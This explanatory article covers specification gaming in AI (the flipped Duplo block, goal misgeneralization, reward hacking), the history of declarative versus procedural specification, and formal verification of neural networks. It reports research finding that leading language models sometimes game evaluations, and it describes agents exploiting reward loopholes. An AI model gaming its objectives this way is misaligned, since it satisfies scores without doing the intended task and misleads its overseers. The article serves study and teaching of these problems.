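# Declarative and procedural specification of objectives for AI agents, and how both are gamed

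## What a specification is and what it means to game one

In artificial intelligence, a specification is whatever people give a system or its training process to define correct behaviour. It may be a score that rises when things go well, a set of labelled examples, a logical formula, a list of steps or a paragraph of instructions. A specification can differ from the intent, which is what the person writing it wanted. A system that searches hard for ways to meet its specification will sometimes find one that satisfies it literally without achieving the intent at all. Researchers call this specification gaming.

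### Agents, rewards and training

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook lays out the parts in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it (for a robot, this usually includes the robot's own motors and joints). At each time step the agent receives a description of how things stand, the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The agent's goal is to make the total reward over the whole attempt as large as possible on average. In the simplest case that total is just a sum,

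G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. Because only the total counts, it can pay to accept a poor reward now for a better one later.

The designer has to decide what earns a reward. The textbook suggests that a robot meant to collect empty soda cans might get +1 for each can. To get a robot out of a maze, researchers often subtract 1 point for every time step it spends inside. In these cases the reward is the specification, and the agent has no other information about what its designer wants.

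A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It is now usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. *Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, explains that nobody tells the learner which actions to take, so it has to try them to find out which bring the most reward. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Unlike a programmed system, whose actions follow instructions that a person wrote, a learned system acts according to numbers that nobody chose individually, and people wrote only the objective and the training method.

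A system can also learn from examples instead of rewards. The specification then consists of the examples and a formula that measures how much the system's answers differ from them.

### Intent, specification and behaviour

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the system ends up doing (the revealed specification). In plainer words, these are the intent, the specification and the behaviour. In their example, a robot has to move a mug. The intent is to get the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The specification might be a mathematical expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. This expression uses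 distance as a proxy for avoiding breakage, so a robot that keeps well clear of everything on the table could still set the mug down hard enough to crack it.

The same split occurs when the specification is data. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' resumes from one to five stars. Amazon wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but trained it on the resumes of people the company had hired before, so the specification was in effect to rate resumes like those highly. The tool gave lower ratings to resumes containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", because the company's past hiring had favoured men. It is unclear how much Amazon ever used the tool.

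In both of these examples, the specification does not match the intent. An agent's behaviour can also fail to match the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was exactly what its designers wanted. During training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, and kept doing so when the two no longer coincided. This is usually called goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes gaming to a wrong specification, and misgeneralization to one that leaves several goals open, all of which fit the training data but only some of which the designer would accept on new data. Misgeneralization is therefore a separate problem from gaming and needs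 separate evidence, because a correct specification does not guarantee correct behaviour in a learned system.

### The flipped block

Most later work cites the definition in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which came from a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Specification gaming* applies the term to behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Behaviour must meet both conditions to count. A robot that drops the mug is simply incompetent, because it fails the specification as well as the intent. Delivering the mug safely by a route nobody thought of isn't gaming either, since the robot has done what was specified and what was intended.

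More recent definitions keep the two parts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that developers or users did not intend. Every leading language model tested in the paper did this at least some of the time. When the specification is a reward, gaming it is commonly called "reward hacking", though usage varies. Some writers use the term only for gaming during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring rule.

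Krakovna and colleagues' main example is a robot arm stacking Lego. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to stack two Duplo blocks. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or seven and a half seconds. The designers wanted the arm to pick up a red block from a table and put it on top of a blue one.

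An arm rewarded only for finishing the stack learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate steps. In their published version, the agent gets 0.125 when its fingers are around the first block, 0.25 when that block is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.00 when the blocks are stacked. The 0.25 is meant to reward grasping. They justify the height test in their table by saying that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

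While these rewards were still being designed, the agent found another way to earn the grasping reward. The program measured the block's height from the wrong reference point, its bottom face. That face normally rests on the table, and it can be raised either by lifting the block or by turning it over. The agent flipped the red block so that the bottom face was on top, and received the grasping reward without grasping or stacking anything.

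Krakovna and colleagues describe the agent as having been rewarded for the height of the bottom face, which suggests that higher was better. The published reward instead uses a height threshold, so once the face cleared it, the agent had no reason to do anything more elaborate, such as lifting the block and placing it upside down on the blue one to get the face higher still.

Short retellings leave out that flipping the block would have earned less reward than stacking, if the faulty version used amounts similar to the published ones. These rewards accrue at every step for which the condition holds. With the published amounts, an agent that flips the block after 20 steps of a 150-step episode and then sits still collects 0.25 on each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in all. An agent that takes 100 steps to build the stack collects 1.00 on each of the last 50, or 50, plus anything it earned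 on the way. The agent probably flipped the block because trial and error produces a flip long before it produces a stack. An agent can therefore learn to game a specification even when another behaviour would score higher, if it finds the gaming behaviour first in training and has no easy path from there to the better one.

Popov and colleagues saw other failures of this sort. Some agents learned to grip the block in a way that made stacking it impossible. Others held on to the block and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. The group eventually found a reward that worked, and their trained policies completed the full task from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They noticed and fixed the flip during ordinary engineering, and they could notice it because anyone watching the video could see that there was no stack.

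### Gaming and ingenuity

Whether the flip was a failure depends on what the agent is being trained for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms only wants to know how well an algorithm finds reward. For that purpose, exploiting a loophole is as good as playing as intended, and finding one is a sign of a strong algorithm. The flip is a problem for someone who wants a stack of blocks. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the task specification, since the learning algorithm worked as it should. Careful specification therefore becomes more important as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find loopholes that a weak one may never find.

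Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, a pivotal move that surprised human experts when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. People admire Move 37 and laugh at the flipped block, but training produced both in much the same way, through a search for a high score that turned up something no person had expected. The difference is that AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, while a high bottom face was not what Popov's group wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart.

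A person can tell that the flipped block is not a stack by comparing the behaviour with the designers' intent, which the person happens to know. A program that has only the specification to go by would accept the flip. Giving the program a better description of what the designers wanted creates a new specification, which may have loopholes of its own. In some cases in the middle of the spectrum, knowing roughly what people wanted does little to settle whether a behaviour games the specification. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users' preferences. It can give them good directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and it is hard to say at what point the service becomes manipulation.

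Animals game specifications too. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in trash. The dolphin hid its trash in a corner of the pool and tore off small pieces, trading each one for a fish.

### One task, two kinds of specification

A declarative specification states what must be true and leaves open how the agent brings it about. For the stacking task, it would state that the red block ends up on the blue one and stays there. A procedural specification gives either steps to follow, such as grasping the red block, lifting it, placing it and releasing it, or a process whose output becomes the objective. Popov's shaped reward combined the two kinds, using a sequence of steps with a small statement about the world to check each one.

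Sutton and Barto think a reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. In Popov's experiments, an arm given only a "blocks stacked" reward made no progress when both blocks started on the table. The same reward worked when each attempt began partway along a successful run by an already trained controller. Every agent then learned the task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. A reward that stated only the goal was therefore enough, provided that knowledge of how to reach it came from elsewhere, in this case the starting positions.

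Some goals are also hard to state formally. People easily understand "on" and "stays", but a computer needs conditions it can evaluate. In a simulator, the exact positions of both blocks are available, so "on" can be defined geometrically. On a real robot, Popov and colleagues note, even measuring the positions would take extra equipment. "Stays" is harder in a different way, because it concerns a stretch of time and a reward arrives one step at a time. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, an idea they call the reward hypothesis. For a goal such as giving good advice, however, it is not obvious which measurements a reward formula would use.

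Both forms can be gamed. The four steps do not mention the blue block, so an arm that grasps the red block, lifts it, and puts it back down on the bare table completes them all. The statement rules that out, but a red block balanced upside down on the blue one arguably satisfies it. Krakovna and colleagues sketch a fuller version, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, and they add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. An arm that holds the red block in place and never lets go would still satisfy their version.

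## What makes a specification declarative or procedural

The two specifications of the stacking task are easy to tell apart, but a suite of automatic tests or a scoring model trained on human judgements is harder to classify. People now give AI agents many such objectives.

### Two definitions

Consider every trajectory that an agent could produce in its environment. A declarative specification gives a condition that each trajectory either meets or fails, and so picks out a set of acceptable trajectories:

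A = {τ : φ(τ)}

Here τ is a trajectory and φ is the condition, so A contains exactly the trajectories that satisfy the condition. Often the condition concerns only the result, such as where the blocks are at the end. Some declarative specifications rank trajectories from better to worse instead of defining a set. Either way, someone with the specification and a full record of what happened can work out how well the agent did without knowing how it chose its actions.

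A procedural specification is a set of instructions whose meaning comes from what happens when a person or machine follows them. Sometimes the agent follows them itself. A robot arm told to grasp, lift, place and release behaves correctly if it performs those steps in that order. In other cases, people run a process first and use its output as the agent's objective. A company might ask its staff to compare pairs of answers from a language model, train another network to predict their choices, and reward the language model according to the predictions. The objective is then whatever the predictor scores highly, and nobody could have written it down before running the process.

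### The advice taker and Planner

The distinction began as a question about how to instruct computers. In 1958, programmers did this mainly with commands. That year John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the advice taker. In an MIT progress report, he and Minsky describe it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones.

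McCarthy saw advantages in both commands and declarative sentences. Commands already lay out the procedure, so a machine carries them out faster, and they don't require prior knowledge in the machine. Declarative sentences let a machine use its prior knowledge and work out consequences. Their order also matters much less, so an instructor can add an afterthought without knowing exactly what state the machine is in. McCarthy explains in *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I* that his group developed the programming language LISP for experiments with the advice taker, and that LISP had to handle both kinds of sentence.

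By the late 1960s, many researchers expected logic to be central to AI, and they were building programs called theorem provers. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) describes how these programs stored facts as logical statements in one large database, and a general-purpose inference engine combined them to derive new statements. The engine treated all statements alike, and people had no good way to tell it which facts would help with which problem, so the number of combinations to try grew explosively.

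Terry Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives a small example. The fact that every dog has an owner becomes

∀x (Dog(x) → ∃y Owner(x, y))

which reads "for every x, if x is a dog, then there is some y that owns x". Given this and the fact that Fido is a dog, a theorem prover can answer "yes" when someone asks whether anyone owns Fido, even if nobody has entered the owner's name. Each such fact holds regardless of what else is in the database, so people can add new ones freely. But Winograd reports that the existing systems usually coped with fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten.

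He places ordinary programs at the opposite pole. A programmer decides in advance which piece of knowledge the computer will use at each moment, so the computer wastes no time searching. But changing one subroutine can disrupt others that depend on it, and the program does only what its programmer planned.

Carl Hewitt's programming language Planner, which he designed at MIT at the end of the 1960s, lay between these poles. Winograd shows one fact in both notations. In logic it reads

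∀x, y, z (On(x, z) ∧ On(z, y) → On(x, y))

meaning that if x is on z and z is on y, then x is on y. The Planner version is an instruction: to establish that x is on y, establish that x is on some z, and then that z is on y. Another Planner rule for the same goal tells the system to clear the top of y, grasp x, move to y and let go. This is nearly the four-step procedure for stacking. The rule's heading names the state that the steps should bring about, but none of the steps checks whether x actually ended up on y.

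Several researchers at MIT favored the procedural approach. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert argue that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge in procedural ways, rather than on a few general principles. Winograd had already written the grammar of SHRDLU, a system that conversed about toy blocks and moved them around, as a program. In that grammar, the word "and" is roughly an instruction to "look for another one like the one you just found". Winograd concedes that for very simple grammar rules, a program differs little from a list of rules, except that it makes the order of operations explicit. He thought procedures became useful once the grammar was complicated.

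The dispute had a name by 1975, when Winograd published a chapter with "the declarative/procedural controversy" in its title. Rapaport (2001) lists the chapter in *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy*, which begins with an essay by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle on the difference between knowing how and knowing that. Daniel Bobrow's *Dimensions of Representation* (1975) was already treating the matter as an engineering question, including "procedural declarative tradeoffs" among many design choices, such as how to keep a representation up to date.

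Newell calls the dispute over declarative and procedural representation the closest thing to a public controversy in AI's short history. Work on theorem proving nearly stopped as a result, but the arguments were mostly inconclusive. In his view neither side could have won, because both kinds of representation are "necessary to make any computation at all happen". Facts in a database have no effect until a procedure uses them, and a procedure needs something to work on.

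### From knowledge to requirements

Winograd and his opponents were arguing about what a system should know, whereas a specification defines what it should do. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, had already used logical statements for this second purpose in 1969. He wrote

P {Q} R

to mean that if P is true before program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Suppose that Q should find the square root of a whole number n, rounded down to a whole number r. The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². For n = 30, only r = 5 will do, because 30 lies between 25 and 36. One program might count upwards from zero until it goes too far, and another might keep halving the range in which the answer could lie. The postcondition accepts both and mentions neither.

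Robert Kowalski reconciled the two sides of the earlier dispute in his 1979 paper "Algorithm = Logic + Control". The logic is the knowledge an algorithm uses to solve a problem, and the control is the strategy for using that knowledge. Kowalski held that the logic determines what an algorithm means, while the control affects only its efficiency. Pat Hayes had similarly argued in 1973 that computation is controlled deduction.

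Winograd's fact about blocks illustrates the idea. Planner works backwards from the goal, looking for some z that could link x to y. Winograd also describes production systems, a design by Newell and Herbert Simon in which rules respond to whatever is in a short-term memory. There the same fact works forwards: whenever the memory contains "x is on y" and "y is on z", a rule adds "x is on z". The logic is the same and the control is different. (In practice control can affect more than speed. A careless backward search can call this particular rule to answer its own sub-question, over and over, and never finish.)

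Kowalski's equation suggests examining any specification by removing everything that concerns control and checking whether anything that remains determines which behaviour is right. For the square root program, the postcondition remains. For the company that rewards its language model according to a network trained on staff choices, very little remains, because the objective got its content from collecting those choices and training the network.

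### SQL and the competitor test

Adam Chlipala, who works on machine-checked proofs about software, expects developers to start routinely throwing away their code and regenerating it from specifications. In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* (Chlipala, 2026), he writes that a specification, unlike an ordinary program, describes what people want rather than how to accomplish it, and often leaves choices open for whoever implements it.

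His example is SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A query might specify that the answer should contain the names of all customers in Oslo who bought something this year. The database engine, the software that answers the query, can find those names by reading through every customer record or by starting from this year's sales. Unless the query specifies an order, the engine can also return the names in any order.

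Many SQL users do influence the "how". They inspect the engine's plans for slow steps and declare indexes, extra data structures that may speed up a search. For this reason, Chlipala places specifications and programs on a spectrum. Declaring an index doesn't change the correct answer, so in Kowalski's terms it is control added to the logic.

Chlipala proposes a thought experiment to test whether a specification leaves too much open. A company imagines its biggest competitor writing any program that meets the specification, and the specification passes if the company would accept every such program. The Oslo query fails because the competitor could supply an engine that takes a week to return the right names. Chlipala notes that SQL queries typically contain no performance requirements, and he would like future systems to allow them. A time limit would rule out the slow engine without specifying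 how to build a fast one.

Chlipala acknowledges that leaving choices open can also create side channels, through which a system's incidental behaviour leaks information. If the specification leaves the order of the list open, the competitor might put the biggest spenders first and so reveal something that the person reading it has no right to know. Where such choices matter, Chlipala would fix them in the overall specification and leave freedom only in internal components, where outsiders cannot see the difference.

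Users may also come to depend on features that no developer promised, and a newly generated program could meet the specification but drop them. Chlipala's main answer for now is that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help avoid them. This is reasonable advice for a database, but much of what people want from an AI agent is also undocumented. Chlipala describes AI alignment as perhaps the hardest case of writing a complete enough specification.

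His test fits specification gaming closely if an optimising agent replaces the competitor. The agent isn't trying to harm the company, but if it finds a program that meets the specification and that the company would hate, the specification gives it no reason to reject that program.

### What the distinction does not mean

Whether a specification is declarative is a separate question from whether it is formal, though people often confuse the two. "The red block is on the blue one" is an informal declarative specification, and a cooking recipe is an informal procedural one. Hoare's postcondition is formal and declarative, while a computer program is formal and procedural. Chlipala wants to keep natural language out of specifications altogether, because he thinks reliably regenerating large programs requires an unambiguous text. He is happy for AI assistants to draft specifications, as long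 as the final review and testing apply to the unambiguous version. His argument for formality would apply equally to a list of steps.

Both declarative and procedural specifications can concern either outcomes or processes. A declarative specification can restrict the process as much as its writer likes. For example, "the arm never touches the green block" and "the arm grasps the block before it lifts it" are both statements about a whole trajectory. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for making such statements, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A procedure can depend on outcomes alone, as when judges compare photographs of finished stacks and their votes decide which arm did better.

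Finally, the distinction between declarative and procedural specifications is separate from the distinction between stating values directly and leaving them to be worked out. Suppose one will leaves a house to whichever of three children needs it most, and another leaves it to whichever child wins a family vote. Both leave the heir to be worked out, but the first is declarative and the second is procedural. If the executor of the first will gives the house to a child who is already rich, the other children can use the will's wording to show that this was a mistake. If a properly held vote under the second will chooses the rich child, there is no mistake, because that will contains no standard apart from the vote.

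### Ten cases

The table applies the definitions to objectives that people give to programs and AI agents.

| Specification | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query | Declarative | It defines the correct answer and leaves the method of search open. |
| Postcondition | Declarative | It is true or false of the result, whichever program produced it. |
| LTL formula | Declarative | It is true or false of a whole trajectory, even when it concerns the order of steps. |
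| Markov reward (a number for each single transition) | Declarative, as an ordering | The totals rank trajectories and leave the choice of actions open. |
| Shaping reward | Between | The totals rank trajectories, but the designer chose the amounts to mark out a route. |
| Grades for single steps | Mostly procedural | Credit goes to the steps whatever the result, though a grader may judge each step by a stated condition. |
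| Test suite | Between | Each test states what should happen in one case, but a run of the suite decides what passes. |
| Reward model learned from human judgements | Procedural in origin, an ordering once trained | It ranks any answer, but only the judgements and the training fix the ranking. |
| Written constitution (a document of principles for an AI system) | Mostly declarative, and informal | It describes acceptable conduct, but someone or something has to interpret it. |
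| "Do what we would want if we knew more" | Declarative in form, procedural in content | The sentence states a condition, but only an imagined process of learning and reflection gives it content. |

A shaping reward can train an agent well even if it misdescribes what the designers want. With the amounts that Popov's group published (0.25 a step for a raised block, 1.00 for a stack), an arm that lifts the block after 20 of the 150 steps and then holds it collects 32.5, the same as an arm that flips it. An arm that fumbles for 125 steps, holds the block for 5 and has it stacked for the last 20 collects only 5 × 0.25 + 20 × 1.00 = 21.25. The reward therefore ranks an arm that never stacks anything above an arm that succeeds late. The designers chose the amounts to lead a learning agent from one stage to the next, not to rank holding above stacking, and they judged the amounts by whether the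 trained arm could stack.

Some specifications are partly declarative and partly procedural because they have layers. An LTL formula may contain the basic statement "the block is on the table", and a camera with a trained classifier may decide when that statement is true. The formula is declarative, but the procedure that connects it to the world can make mistakes. A written constitution has a similar structure when a developer uses a language model to score answers against its principles, because the rewards come from the scoring rather than directly from the document's description of good conduct. It makes sense to classify each layer separately, since an agent can exploit one even when the others are sound.

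"Do what we would want if we knew more" is difficult for another reason. It has the form of a description, like the will that favours the neediest child. But people broadly agree on what need is and can gather evidence about it, whereas what they would want after learning more may depend on what they learn first, who teaches them and how long they reflect. If different courses of reflection lead to different wishes, the sentence has no definite content until someone chooses a course, and that choice is a procedural specification. If all reasonable courses lead to the same wishes, the sentence describes something definite and the procedure is only a way of finding it.

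### Kind or degree

There is a good argument that the distinction is only one of degree. Any procedure with a definite output also defines the set of behaviours it accepts, and any condition that a computer can evaluate also gives a procedure for checking it. Chlipala mentions specifications that happen to be executable, so developers can run tests against the specification itself. If people can translate each form into the other, the remaining difference seems to be how much a specification fixes in advance, which is a matter of degree. Winograd's simple grammar also supports this view, because it looks nearly the same written as rules and as a program.

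The translation preserves which behaviours count as correct, but not what makes them correct. Suppose someone runs a square root program on 30 and gets 6. By the postcondition, the program is wrong, because 36 is more than 30. Now suppose the company has no postcondition and has declared the program itself to be the standard. Then 6 is right by definition, and anyone who objects has to appeal to what the company meant. The family vote works the same way. A declarative specification provides a standard by which a run can be mistaken, while a procedural one makes the run itself the standard, so the two differ in kind even when they accept exactly the same behaviours.

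Whole specifications still vary by degree, because most mix parts of both kinds in different proportions. Which kind a part belongs to can also depend on how people use it. When a program passes every test and then crashes, its developers normally conclude that the tests missed something. They were using the suite as evidence about a requirement that they could have stated, at least roughly, without the tests. This evidence is limited, as Chlipala explains, because tests cover only particular cases, while a proof covers all of them. If someone trains an agent with a reward for passing the same suite, the test results define success during training, and the agent gets no reward for meeting the requirement that the developers had in mind.

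## Which properties of a neural network can be stated formally

When a program passes its tests and then crashes, its developers can usually work out which requirement the tests missed. This is harder for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, because nobody knows a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that people traditionally use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing the outputs from the inputs. In such cases they often lack a specification too.

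The postcondition for a square root is easier to write than the program, because people can check an answer without knowing how to find it. A pedestrian detector has no such easier condition, because it only answers yes or no. Any condition that a computer could evaluate on every image, and that was true exactly when the image showed a pedestrian, would already be a pedestrian detector. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a task that mimics human perception, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*.

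Their survey still lists many properties that researchers have formalised. Most of these relate a network's answers to one another, or restrict its answers in situations that people can describe with numbers, so they avoid defining the concept.

### Robustness

Let f(x) be the label that a network gives to an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values. The network is locally robust at x if

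for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x)

In words, no input within distance ε of x gets a different label. Distance is often measured as the largest change to any single number in the list. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 1, the formula covers every image made by changing any of the values by at most one step, which no viewer would notice. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. There can be up to 3³⁰⁷² such images, a number with more than 1,400 digits, so nobody could test them all. Robustness became a major research topic after Szegedy and colleagues found that invisible changes to pixels could change the labels that even the most accurate networks gave.

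The formula does not mention pedestrians, so a network that labels every image "pedestrian" satisfies it everywhere. Researchers therefore usually take an image that a person has labelled correctly and require the network to give the same label throughout its neighbourhood. This requirement relies on the person's judgment and covers only images close to the labelled one.

Ideally the requirement would cover every image the camera might encounter. This set, known as the data manifold, has no precise mathematical definition in most cases, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training images.

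It may seem better to require robustness around all possible inputs at once:

for all x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε → f(x₁) = f(x₂)

Only a useless network can satisfy this requirement literally. Suppose we blend a photograph with a pedestrian into one without, in steps smaller than ε. If no step changes the label, both photographs have the same label. The version of global robustness in Seshia and colleagues' survey requires only that the two outputs be similar in some suitable sense, which allows gradual change. Another version allows the label to change near the boundary between two classes.

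Some harmless changes to an image are large when measured in pixels. Moving a car from the left of a picture to the right alters thousands of pixel values, yet a car detector should give the same answer. Seshia and colleagues call this semantic invariance. Developers can formalise it without defining "car" by listing the transformations that should make no difference, such as shifting and scaling.

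### An aircraft-avoidance property

Hoare's preconditions and postconditions also apply to networks:

for all x: P(x) → Q(x, f(x))

Here P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. This form suits networks whose inputs are measured quantities with a known meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its benchmark version consists of 45 small networks. Each network takes five inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

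The engineers who designed the software wrote a set of properties for it. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft (the intruder) is directly ahead and moving towards the network's own aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave the numerical version in *Reluplex* (2017). The upper limits on speed and heading in the table are the largest values the networks accept.

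| Input | Range in Property 3 | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | Very close |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | Within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | 3.10 to π radians | Within about 2.4 degrees of head-on |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | Fast |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | Fast |

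The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. Suppose that for one input in these ranges the scores, in the order above, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. "Strong left" has the lowest score, so the network advises it and the property holds for that input. If the first score were 0.05, the network would advise "clear of conflict" and violate the property. A verifier has to show that no input in the ranges violates the property.

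The formula covers far fewer situations than the English sentence. Even at the greatest distance and lowest speeds it allows, the two aircraft would meet in about 0.93 seconds (1,800 / (980 + 960)). An intruder ten seconds away on the same course is also directly ahead and approaching, but the formula does not apply to it. Relative heading runs from −π to π, so an intruder with a heading of −3.10 is as nearly head-on as one with 3.10, but the formula excludes it. The property also does not specify which way to turn, so a network that advised "strong left" in every situation would satisfy it.

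### Monotonicity and fairness

A network is monotonic if raising an input never lowers the output:

for all x₁, x₂: x₁ ≤ x₂ → f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

Here "≤" stands for whatever ordering suits the task. In Seshia and colleagues' example, a bank uses a network to decide on loans. If two applicants differ only in income and the bank lends to the one with the lower income, it should lend to the other too. The bank can state this requirement without knowing who will repay.

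Fairness is harder because researchers have formalised it in several ways. One approach, individual fairness, requires similar people to get similar decisions, and someone has to define which people are similar. Another, demographic parity, concerns whole groups:

P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

Suppose 500 people from each of groups A and B apply, and the network approves 300 from A and 150 from B. The approval rates are 60% and 30%, so the network violates demographic parity. But if it approved exactly those applicants who earn more than a fixed amount, people with equal incomes got the same decision, and anyone who considers income the only relevant similarity may find nothing unfair.

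Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same decision if a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different. To check this, developers need a causal model of what else would have changed in that person's life. Changing only the entry for sex on the form is not enough, because other entries can carry the same information, as "women's chess club captain" did on the resumes that Amazon's tool rated. Each definition of fairness can be written as a formula, but people still have to decide which one they mean by "fair".

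### Properties that compare several runs

Some of these requirements differ in kind from "never enter state q". To find a violation of that rule, an observer needs only one trajectory that enters q. Such a requirement is a trace property, where a trace is a record of one run: a trajectory for an agent, or an input and its output for a classifier. If S is the set of all traces that a system can produce and P is the set of acceptable traces, the system satisfies the property when

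S ⊆ P

Monotonicity does not fit this form. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who earns 50,000. That decision may be perfectly acceptable. It becomes a violation only if the bank would also approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns 40,000. No single decision shows the fault, so no list of acceptable decisions can express the requirement. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on the whole set of traces. A hyperproperty H is a collection of acceptable sets, and the system satisfies it when

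S ∈ H

Hyperproperties are declarative too, but they pick out acceptable systems instead of acceptable trajectories.

Robustness can be a property of single runs or of pairs of runs. Around one fixed image with a known label, it is a trace property, because a single nearby image that the network mislabels proves a violation. In its general form, it concerns all pairs of nearby inputs, so detecting a violation requires comparing two runs. Seshia and colleagues note that properties of pairs are in theory not much harder to verify than trace properties. A verifier can treat two copies of the network as one larger network and search for a pair of inputs that violates the property.

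Demographic parity is further from being a trace property. Even two decisions cannot prove a violation, because the requirement concerns rates across a population. Checking it requires a probability distribution over applicants, or at least a large sample of them.

### What verifiers can prove

Researchers compare their verifiers each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) lists the seventh competition for July 2026. The figures here come from the sixth, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

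Many of the best tools calculate with ranges of values. Suppose a neuron outputs the larger of 0 and 2a − b, where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. Then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2. A tool can repeat this calculation layer by layer until it has ranges for the final scores. If no scores within those ranges would violate the property, the tool has proved the property for every input in the original ranges.

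Simple ranges can be too wide. If two neurons both output a, their difference is always 0, but from the ranges alone we can only conclude that it lies between −1 and 1. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, therefore use linear expressions as bounds, which preserve some relationships between neurons. When the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, but the number of cases can grow enormously. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is always fast.

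The competition included 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. They give a sense of the range:

| Benchmark | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Conditions on advisories, given ranges for five measurements |
| ViT (small image transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives tiny pixel changes |
| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives tiny pixel changes |
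| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | A generated image shows a vehicle at roughly the requested distance |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

These are the sizes of the networks in the problems that researchers posed, and tools did not necessarily prove everything about the large ones in the table. VGGNet16 was in the competition's extended track because fewer than half of the participants voted for it to be in the regular track. Difficulty also depends on factors other than size, such as how many input numbers vary. In the cGAN problems, only five do, however large the network is. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems within the time limits, proving 1,493 properties and finding violations of 1,082 others.

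The ViT networks are the closest in design to language models, which are also transformers. Their designers limited them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is more than 90,000 times as large as either network.

VNN-LIB, the language in which researchers write the properties, also limits what they can state. A query describes a violation, and the verifier searches for an input that fits the description. For Property 3, the query combines the five input ranges with the condition that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If no input fits, the property holds. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allows only one network with one input list and one output list, and queries cannot refer to neurons inside the network. It also lacks trigonometric functions, so a benchmark on electrical grids, which needs sines and cosines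 to state the physical constraints, builds those calculations into the network itself.

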